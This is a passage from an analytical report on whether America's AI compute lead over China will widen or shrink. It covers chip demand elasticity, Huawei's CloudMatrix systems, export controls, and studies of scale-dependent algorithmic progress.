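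Efficiency gains don't change these ratios, but they do increase the absolute difference in output. If one point of compute can run 100,000 copies of a model, 74 points can run 7.4 million and 9 points can run 900,000, a difference of 6.5 million. If each copy then needs a tenth of the compute, the totals rise to 74 million and 9 million, and the difference grows to 65 million. But shared progress shrinks the absolute difference in loss.

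Heim describes the copies as virtual employees who could work on drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research, and he expects the extra productivity to compound. His argument is strongest if the last million copies are about as useful as the first million. But people would probably assign the first copies to the most valuable work, so eight times as many copies may produce less than eight times the value.

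The number of workers also depends on which models a country runs. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less to use than closed models of the same measured intelligence. A follower with efficient open models might therefore run more copies than its chip total suggests. However, prices include profit margins and don't directly measure compute, and American companies can run the same open models on their larger stock of chips.

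### Cheaper use and the demand for chips

When greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some of the resource savings. This is called the rebound effect. In the extreme case, known as backfire or the Jevons paradox, use grows so much that total consumption of the resource rises. If a country needed only a fixed amount of AI, efficiency gains would eventually give it enough compute, and the leader's larger total would matter less, but the rebound effect increases the amount of AI used. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the Jevons paradox to AI and asserts, without measuring it, that DeepSeek's cheap model caused an explosion of demand in January 2025.

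If an efficiency gain cuts both the compute and the price of each use by a factor of x, usage rises by a factor of x^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Total compute then changes by a factor of x^(e − 1), so it rises only if e is greater than 1.

A hypothetical country owns 12 units of compute but needs 24 to meet its present demand. Efficiency then improves tenfold, and prices fall by the same factor.

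| Elasticity | Usage | Compute needed | Enough with 12 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 7.6 units | Yes |
| 1.0 | 10x | 24 units | No |
| 1.2 | 16x | 38 units | No |

Elasticity estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, the most similar older market. Researchers put the elasticity for Amazon's early cloud service at 1.2 in 2013, but later work found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 and, in another setting, about 0.5. For language models, Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run elasticities just above 1, which they interpret as leaving limited scope for the Jevons paradox. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a newsletter analysis by whoisnnamdi, estimates almost exactly 1.

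*State of AI* (2026) finds a much weaker response on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to models from many developers. Models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. It doesn't show how much usage would grow if every model became cheaper at once, or what companies would build if they had several years to adapt.

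*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a decline of roughly 3.9x a year. Usage rose faster. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, a 330-fold increase in two years.

Falling prices can plausibly explain only part of this growth. Prices that fall 3.9-fold a year fall about 15-fold in two years. With an elasticity of 1, that would raise usage 15-fold, leaving another factor of 22 to explain. The calculation is rough because it combines market-wide prices with usage at one company that gives away many of its AI services, but better models and new products must have contributed a great deal.

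Token counts also exaggerate the growth in useful work. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out that token counts mostly reflect computing effort, not real use or practical value. A model that reasons at length before answering uses many more tokens for the same question. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price per completed task, but its data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen.

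Customers have used part of the savings to buy better models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) summarises research in which average prices, weighted by usage, stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a passage from the later journal version reporting that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The usual rebound calculation misses this demand because it holds product quality constant.

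Alphabet, Google's parent company, is still expanding its compute as fast as it can pay for it. Its capital investment was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). It plans to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company was adding capacity to keep up with demand and its new Gemini 4 Argon model had drawn heavy use despite limited capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

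These figures are weak evidence that lower prices alone cause backfire, but much better evidence that efficiency gains have not yet left a large developer with spare chips. While demand grows this quickly, a country with more compute can serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. A country short of chips has to turn customers away, raise prices or take compute from research. This advantage would weaken if demand levelled off, and Alphabet's negative cash flow shows how much of the current expansion depends on future revenue.

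### Anthropic's case for a lasting American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a compute advantage will widen the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. It also wants the US government to tighten export controls and act against Chinese companies that distil American models.

Anthropic argues that algorithmic improvements multiply compute and cannot replace it. It says developers with more compute can run more experiments and discover more improvements, and that AI systems will increasingly help build their successors. It therefore holds that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which produces a durable lead in AI.

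The paper estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and that stricter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With equal algorithms and 12x annual growth, an 11-fold ratio gives a lag of just under 12 months. A 24-month lag would require an effective ratio of 144. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore depends on an additional factor, such as algorithms 13 times as efficient as China's, a rapidly growing compute ratio or slower overall progress.

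The ratio of American to Chinese compute may grow. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese developers also use American chips bought before the export controls, smuggled in, or rented abroad.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed these routes and limited distillation, and its lead is growing. In the other, it has not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The second scenario is hard to reconcile with the claim that a compute lead compounds automatically. If China can stay close with much less compute, the lead depends heavily on how well American companies protect their models and methods.

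Anthropic also concedes that China could more than make up for having slightly weaker AI by adopting it faster across its economy and security services and selling it cheaply abroad.

### When a fixed level of capability is enough

The best objection to this view is that a lasting lead may give little advantage if all that matters is reaching a fixed level of capability. In the example with three developers, the secondary actor reaches Capability X in year 6 even though the large investor remains far ahead. If X is the ability to help design a biological weapon, the secondary actor still has that ability, even though the large investor has a more advanced model.

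A lead does give the leader time to prepare, in this case four years, and may also provide better defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could use its stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them, and could run many more copies to do so. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to create. Some dangerous tools may not need frontier compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3.

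Many commercial users don't need the best model either. In the OpenRouter data that whoisnnamdi analysed, the median user chose a model far below the smartest one available, and even the 90th percentile of usage was well below it. A follower can compete directly with the leader for these customers by offering an adequate model at a lower price. But the median score rose during 2025, which shows that the level they consider adequate is rising, so a follower has to keep improving to keep them.

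Heim's argument also limits the objection, because total compute continues to matter after both countries have passed the threshold for uses that need many copies of a model. A health service that wants an AI assistant for every doctor needs enough chips to run them all, even if the model stopped improving years ago. Total compute matters much less for designing a weapon, since a few copies of an adequate model might be enough.

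## The view that the gap could reverse

Efficiency gains that both countries share can't put the follower ahead, because they multiply each side's compute by the same factor. To overtake, the follower needs better algorithms that the leader can't copy, or a stock of chips that grows faster than the leader's for years. Analysts who take this possibility seriously mostly make conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if chips stopped improving or if AI took until the 2030s to become decisive.

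### What a reversal requires

If the follower has an algorithmic advantage of A, its methods need 1/A as much compute as the leader's for the same result. If the leader also has R times the follower's compute, its effective compute is R/A times the follower's, so the follower is ahead when A is larger than R. For example, if R is 16 and A is 20, the follower has 1.25 times the leader's effective compute. If effective compute grows 12x a year, that is a lead of about one month (ln 1.25 / ln 12 = 0.09 years). An advantage of 100 would give a lead of about nine months.

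*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found efficiency differences of up to 61x between developers, so advantages above 16x do occur. But 61x is the largest difference it found, and the follower needs its advantage over the leader, who is unlikely to be among the least efficient developers.

The advantage also lasts only until the leader copies the method and trains a model with it, perhaps six months later. To stay ahead, the follower would have to keep making discoveries of this size faster than the leader could copy them.

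Physical compute is harder to copy but slower to build. Suppose the follower's stock grows by a factor of g_follower each year and the leader's by g_leader. After t years the ratio is R × (g_leader / g_follower)^t, which falls to 1 after

years to parity = ln R / (ln g_follower − ln g_leader)

With R = 16 and illustrative annual growth of 4x for the follower and 2.5x for the leader, the follower catches up in 2.77 / 0.47, or about six years. In that time the leader's stock grows about 220-fold and the follower's about 3,600-fold.

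| Follower's yearly growth | Leader's yearly growth | Years to parity from R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.5x | 5.9 |
| 3x | 2.5x | 15 |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | never |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 5.4 |

Growth in 2026 looks most like the third row. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops (an exaflop here is 10¹⁸ operations a second) at the end of September, up 146% in a year, or growth of about 2.5x, according to a ministry official quoted in Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*. Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute added worldwide each quarter also grows 2.5x a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, and five American companies held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure describes a total and the worldwide figure describes additions, but a total built from additions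 that grow 2.5x a year eventually grows at the same rate, so on these numbers China is keeping pace but not catching up.

A follower can combine better algorithms with faster growth. If it keeps a fourfold algorithmic advantage, it can catch up by reducing R from 16 to 4, which takes about three years instead of six at the rates in the first row.

### A new method from the side with fewer chips

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas makes the case that a breakthrough is possible. He argues that AI's heavy use of compute comes from the Transformer architecture, which researchers developed to exploit the graphics chips they had, and isn't inevitable. China has a strong reason to look for an alternative, and a method that needs far less compute would make American chip controls less relevant. Harithas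 points out that Chinese companies have skipped a stage of technology before. BYD became a leading maker of electric cars without mastering the combustion engine, and Huawei grew in telecommunications by concentrating on internet telephony instead of traditional switches.

These precedents fit AI poorly in one respect. A factory that makes combustion engines is little use for making batteries, but a data centre full of Nvidia chips can usually run a new algorithm. A more efficient method would therefore also help the leader, unless it needed hardware that the leader lacked. Harithas mentions two possibilities: chips that imitate the brain's structure and chips made of materials such as graphene instead of silicon. He doesn't estimate when either might compete with ordinary AI chips, and he acknowledges that China could invest heavily in the wrong technology.

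The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, doubts that either country could keep a better method to itself. Ideas spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs, as Epoch AI also notes. A government could isolate its researchers on a military base, but many would quit and progress would slow.

The group also doubts that China could win by having more researchers. It models AI systems increasing the research workforce 1,000-fold while compute stays constant, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold. It infers that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference. That inference is hasty, because if speed rises as a fixed power of talent, the same figures imply that four times the talent brings about 1.9 times the speed, which would be a large advantage if it lasted. However, this calculation assumes equal compute, which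 China doesn't have, and the leader would still learn of many of China's results.

### Putting a country's chips into one project

A country with fewer chips could still have the largest AI project. Harithas estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, with the American chips also more powerful on average. He argued that China could still build clusters as large as the biggest American ones, which then had about 100,000 chips, and possibly keep up as those grew to several hundred thousand.

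The AI Futures Project made a similar calculation using shares of the world's advanced chips. It estimated that the United States had about 75% in 2024 and China had 15%, but American chips were spread across many companies, and Google had only about 15% of the world total. In the group's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The fivefold gap between the countries becomes a gap of 1.5x to 2x between their largest projects, equal to two or three months of growth at 12x a year. The group forecast a lag of three to six months through 2028.

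If China committed its full 15% and the leading American company had only 10% to 15%, the Chinese project would match or overtake it. But China would have no chips left to serve customers, and the United States could respond by pooling its own chips. In late 2026 China's compute was still divided among Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and many smaller developers. Harithas also expects the strategy to fail in the long run, because he thinks a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from smuggled, modified and domestic ones.

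### If chips stop improving

The leader's compute grows because it buys more chips and because each new chip is faster. If the best chips stopped getting faster, the leader's compute would grow more slowly, while the follower could still improve its chips to match the leader's.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Nvidia makes 50% more chips each year. If those chips were no better than the previous year's, Nvidia's output of computing power would grow only 1.5x a year. A follower growing 2.5x a year would then close a 16-fold gap in 5.4 years, as in the last row of the table. It would need to do so before its own chips also stopped improving. Once both countries' chips had stopped improving, the result would depend on which country could build more factories and power stations.

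Harithas adds that the leader's way of making chips may not remain the best one. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and China can't buy them. In the 1980s, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray printing because optical methods seemed close to their limits, but optical methods kept improving for decades. This history is encouraging for a country shut out of the standard technology, but it also gives reason to distrust predictions that the standard technology is about to stall. McGuire's comparison of company plans shows no such stall. In those plans, Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chip grows from about fivefold in 2025 to seventeenfold in 2027.

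### Electricity in place of efficient chips

A country with plenty of electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, report that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to the entire American grid's. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes advantage of this by linking 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work as one large computer. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 Blackwell chips. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for the speed per chip, which is calculated from them.

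| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3x |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7x |
| Peak speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.3x |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6x |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9x |
| Power per teraflop | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3x |

Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei's system has over five times as many chips, so it is faster overall. It uses more than twice as much electricity per operation. Patel and colleagues give a slightly higher estimate of 2.5 times the power per operation, and 4.1 times the total power.

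Connecting the chips uses part of the extra power. Four of the system's 16 racks hold only network switches, and the system uses 6,912 optical transceivers to carry data. Nvidia announced an optical design for 256 of its H100 chips in 2022 but never produced it, because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Cheap electricity makes the power use of such a design easier to accept.

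The chips also have to exchange data quickly, since peak speed is no use if they spend their time waiting for it. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's engineers report that chips in different parts of the system exchange data at a rate less than 3% below that of neighbouring chips. Running DeepSeek-R1, the system processed 6,688 tokens a second per chip when reading a prompt and 1,943 when writing an answer. They say this was more per unit of peak speed than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. But these are the manufacturer's own tests, they cover serving a model rather than training one, and dividing by peak speed doesn't account for electricity use.

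One gigawatt could power about 6,900 of Nvidia's systems, with a combined peak of 1,240 exaflops. Matching that would take about 4,100 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which would contain 1.6 million Ascend chips and draw 2.3 gigawatts. China could probably supply the additional 1.3 gigawatts, but the chips would be much harder to find. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had stockpiled only enough memory for 1.6 million of them. McGuire expects Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, even on very generous assumptions, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable systems.

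Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of chips, not power. China's electricity supply would matter more if the United States ran short of power, because American companies would have to slow down while China kept building. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can find enough power through 2028 but expects energy to favour China more in the 2030s.

### A growing share of China's own market

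According to Hindustan Times, the Swiss bank UBS thinks the domestic share of China's market for AI processors could reach nearly 90% in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*. The market researcher TrendForce expects nearly 90% as soon as 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That forecast looks premature, because Nvidia still had about 34% of the market in the first half of the year, judging by figures from IDC, another research firm.

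Even if Chinese companies supplied every AI chip sold in China, that wouldn't mean parity with the United States, because their share of the Chinese market doesn't count the chips American companies install at home. The share also rises when imports fall. Tom's Hardware lists sales of about 4 million AI chips in China in 2025, about 1.64 million of them from Chinese companies. If those companies' output grew 83% in 2026, the rate TrendForce predicts for high-end chips, they would supply 3 million. If that were 90% of the market, total sales would be only 3.3 million. The domestic share would have more than doubled, but China would be adding 17% fewer chips than in 2025.

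UBS expects China's domestic chip shipments to rise from 1.7 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2028 and 10.4 million in 2030, according to United Daily News, but to remain 20% to 30% below demand in 2027 and 2028. From 2025 to 2030, the number of chips would grow about 44% a year. To match compute that grows 2.5x a year, each year's chips would also have to be about 1.7 times as powerful as the previous year's.

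McGuire compares Chinese and American output directly. On his most generous assumptions, Huawei's output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the same figures Anthropic cites for those two years. He wants the United States to keep its export controls, so he has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but his assumptions about production have held up reasonably well. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million in the year, slightly above McGuire's middle estimate of 1 million and well below his generous estimate of 2 million.

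The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly estimates that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, according to Feith in a Hudson Institute article.

China could close the gap in new compute much faster by buying American chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would cut that to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The American government approved H200 sales, but China has in effect blocked imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, giving up some compute now in return for a larger chip industry later. The United States has also tightened its rules on remote access, which supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute.

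### LineShine and the TOP500

LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, ranked first in both June and November 2026 on TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers (TOP500, 2026). It reached 2.198 exaflops on the ranking's test, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan, the American machine in second place.

The test measures how fast a computer solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Scientists need this precision for many simulations, but AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process much faster. LineShine has no AI chips, only general-purpose processors. On a separate test that allows less precise numbers for part of the work, it came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). About 26 CloudMatrix systems have the same theoretical speed and would draw 15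 megawatts, compared with LineShine's 42.

The ranking also includes only machines that their owners submit, and most large AI data centres never appear. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told reporters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies took part, according to The Express Tribune (2026). China's total is hard to judge from the list because China stopped submitting its systems in 2023, and LineShine was a surprise exception. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* reports that China has 18 machines on the list and the United States has 163.

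LineShine is better evidence that China can design processors and networks. It performs 52 billion 64-bit operations a second per watt, not far below El Capitan's 61 billion. But building one efficient supercomputer is a much smaller task than producing millions of AI chips a year.

### Why the date matters

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States wins if AI advances quickly and that China is well placed if it doesn't. In 2025 the group forecast that the decisive period would come in 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would take over much of AI research and rapidly improve their successors while China's chip factories were still behind. It expected China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States continued to enforce its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this to the late 2030s.

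The group thinks a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, while a larger lead could last until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong. The argument assumes that there is a decisive period. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually over decades, it matters less which country is ahead in 2028.

The AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold gap. By the parity formula, a follower whose compute grows 4x a year would close that gap in about three and a half years if the leader's grows 2.5x. If that growth began in 2027, China would reach parity around the end of 2030, too late for a decisive period in 2028 but early enough for one in the mid-2030s. If both countries keep growing 2.5x a year, the gap will still be fivefold in 2035. Slower AI progress therefore helps China only if its chip production accelerates in the meantime. McGuire predicts the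 opposite, but his production forecast ends in 2027, before most of the relevant factories could be running.

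## Whether algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale

In the calculations so far, a better algorithm multiplies every country's effective compute by the same factor, so a 16-fold gap stays 16-fold. But some methods save only a small fraction of the compute in a small training run and a large fraction in a large one, so the country with more compute gains more from them.

### Parallel and diverging curves

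Suppose researchers train models of many sizes with an old method and a new one, then plot performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. At any level of performance, the horizontal distance between the curves represents the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed.

```
Same saving at every scale        Larger saving at larger scale

performance                       performance
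|          N      O               |          N             O
|        N      O                 |        N          O
|      N      O                   |      N       O
|    N      O                     |    N    O
|  N      O                       |  N O
+---------------------> compute   +---------------------------> compute
```

An improvement is scale-invariant if its curves are parallel and scale-dependent if they diverge. Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume parallel curves. Ho and colleagues, for example, use the equation C = k log F + b and assume that better algorithms raise b, which shifts the line, without changing its slope k. They acknowledge that progress might change k instead, but leave measuring this to future work.

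Algorithmic improvements widen a compute gap if they work better at larger scale. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises as compute to the power 0.2. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency, then rises as compute to the power 1.2. A leader with 16 times the follower's compute would have 16^1.2, or about 28, times the follower's effective compute.

Scale dependence also affects how long the follower has to wait. Algorithms may appear to improve 3x a year because researchers keep finding new methods, or because existing methods save more compute as training runs grow 4x a year. The table compares these explanations for a 16-fold compute gap. In the middle row, new methods and larger runs each contribute a factor of 1.73 a year.

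| Source of the 3x yearly gain | Effective ratio | Lag if both countries' compute grows 4x a year | Wait if the follower's compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scale-invariant methods | 16 | 13 months | 2.5 years |
| Half new methods, half larger runs | 48 | 19 months | 7 years |
| Larger runs only | 144 | 24 months | never |

The last column shows how long a follower with frozen compute would take to reach the leader's present level. If all progress came from larger runs, that follower would gain nothing by waiting. Export controls would then be much more effective than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest.

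### What Gundlach and colleagues tested

The most detailed attempt to find out how much past progress depended on scale is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT released in November 2025 and later revised. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

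| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW optimiser instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67x |
| Encoding word positions as rotations instead of added waves | 1.44x |
| Using the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05x |

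When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern Transformer at once, the resulting "retro" Transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results implied 3.55 times. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than in the model it came from. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

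They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Together, all the tested changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76x, far below the 22,000x of the older trend.

To see whether scale could explain the difference, the researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted a curve in which reducible loss falls as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

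The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the component changes made since 2017 save about the same share of compute at every size in the experiment. Transformers trained with SGD and AdamW also scaled similarly. The LSTM curve diverges from the Transformer's, needing 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach the lower loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, gives a factor of about 77.

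The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into model size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The older rule wastes little compute in the small runs on which Kaplan's team based it, but more as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from switching to the newer rule using published formulas, and they don't know which developers followed the older one.

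They then extrapolated the efficiency gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical 2023 budget for a notable model. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352x, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x and the scale-invariant changes for 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithmic total.

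### What the result means for a 16-fold gap

The 88% overstates the share of progress that smaller developers missed, because they also gained from switching to Transformers, though by less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the 2023 budget. In logarithms, that is 37% of the 3,360x gain available at the 2023 budget. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have missed much less.

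The fitted exponents give a rough estimate for that follower. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1). If both countries switched from LSTMs to Transformers, a 16-fold compute gap would become about 47-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each country's model. The follower's reducible loss would rise from 20% above the leader's to 29% above it.

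Measured in Transformer compute, however, the gap is still 16-fold. The paper describes the same problem in estimates of progress. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. A ratio of effective compute therefore means little unless the analyst names the older method used for comparison. The lag in months does not have this problem, because it is the same whichever method is used for comparison.

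The switch to Transformers was also a single event. The leading American and Chinese developers all use them now and know about the Chinchilla correction, so these two changes have already had their effect on the gap. Whether the gap widens further depends on whether researchers find more methods whose advantage grows with scale. The paper identifies only two such methods in more than ten years, which is too few to show whether they will.

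### How far the result rests on extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute, and a small error in the slope can greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that scale matters is more robust than the 3,360x estimate.

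How the models were tuned may matter more than how the curves were fitted. Researchers have spent years working out how to train large Transformers, but almost nobody has done this for LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the learning rate for both designs, but better settings might still make the LSTM curve steeper. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. However, a 2021 study of speech models also found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs.

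Epoch AI takes scale dependence seriously but warns against relying too heavily on one paper that extrapolates so far. It adds that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent methods and easier to attribute to better data.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses an earlier version of the paper to estimate progress at constant compute. It compares an efficiency gain of 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 along the historical path of rising compute budgets with a gain of 155x for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Those gains imply that efficiency doubles about every 7 months with rising compute and every 13 months with constant compute. A follower with frozen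 compute needs four doublings to close a 16-fold shortfall, which would take more than four years at the slower rate, compared with a little over two at the faster one. Even the longer estimate is probably too optimistic, because most of the 155x came from the switch to Transformers, which the follower can't make again.

### A smaller study with similar conclusions

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) had already proposed a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but brings little benefit, or even does harm, at low compute.

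They measure each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. For the largest advances, they rely on published results. They estimate a gain of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, based mainly on translation models from 2017, and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts. The 11x figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, so it also includes the effect of every other difference between those models.

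They tested five smaller techniques themselves on two scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

| Technique | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
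|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when a model runs) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of words) | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention (moves data around the chip less) | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The three independent techniques together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

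Sanderson and colleagues consider these results consistent with their labels, since the compute-dependent techniques harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. But neither technique measurably improved the model at either size. The techniques they labeled compute-independent lost about half their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. Taken literally, this result would mean that those techniques help small developers more.

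Both trends are weak evidence, because two model sizes can't establish a curve and the models had not finished training. A small model may also come close to its best loss sooner. Its loss then falls so slowly that even a slight improvement saves many steps and looks like a large gain.

Some of the published figures also conflict. In the same number of steps, the larger model reached a lower loss with sparse attention (3.418) than without modification (3.542). By the paper's formula, the gain from sparse attention should therefore be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. The figures for multi-query attention conflict in the same way.

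Critics who replied to Josephson's post about the work objected that multi-query attention is meant to make a model more efficient to run, so training loss is a poor measure of its value. They also noted that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100. A method can therefore help most at large scale even if finding it took very little compute.

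### Where the two studies agree

Both studies find that the Transformer is the largest advance and that its advantage grows with compute. Both also find that most changes to individual components reduce compute needs by less than 2x. Their estimates for rotary position encoding are similar, at 1.44x in the MIT experiments and 1.35x to 1.87x in the Chicago ones. In both, combining techniques saved less than their separate gains would imply, though only about 5% less in the Chicago tests.

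The MIT study is much stronger evidence on scale dependence because it traces whole curves over a range of model sizes. The Chicago study relies on its authors' reading of the literature for the most important advances. Josephson, a co-author, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all gains to date, but the team's experiments provide little support for a figure that high.

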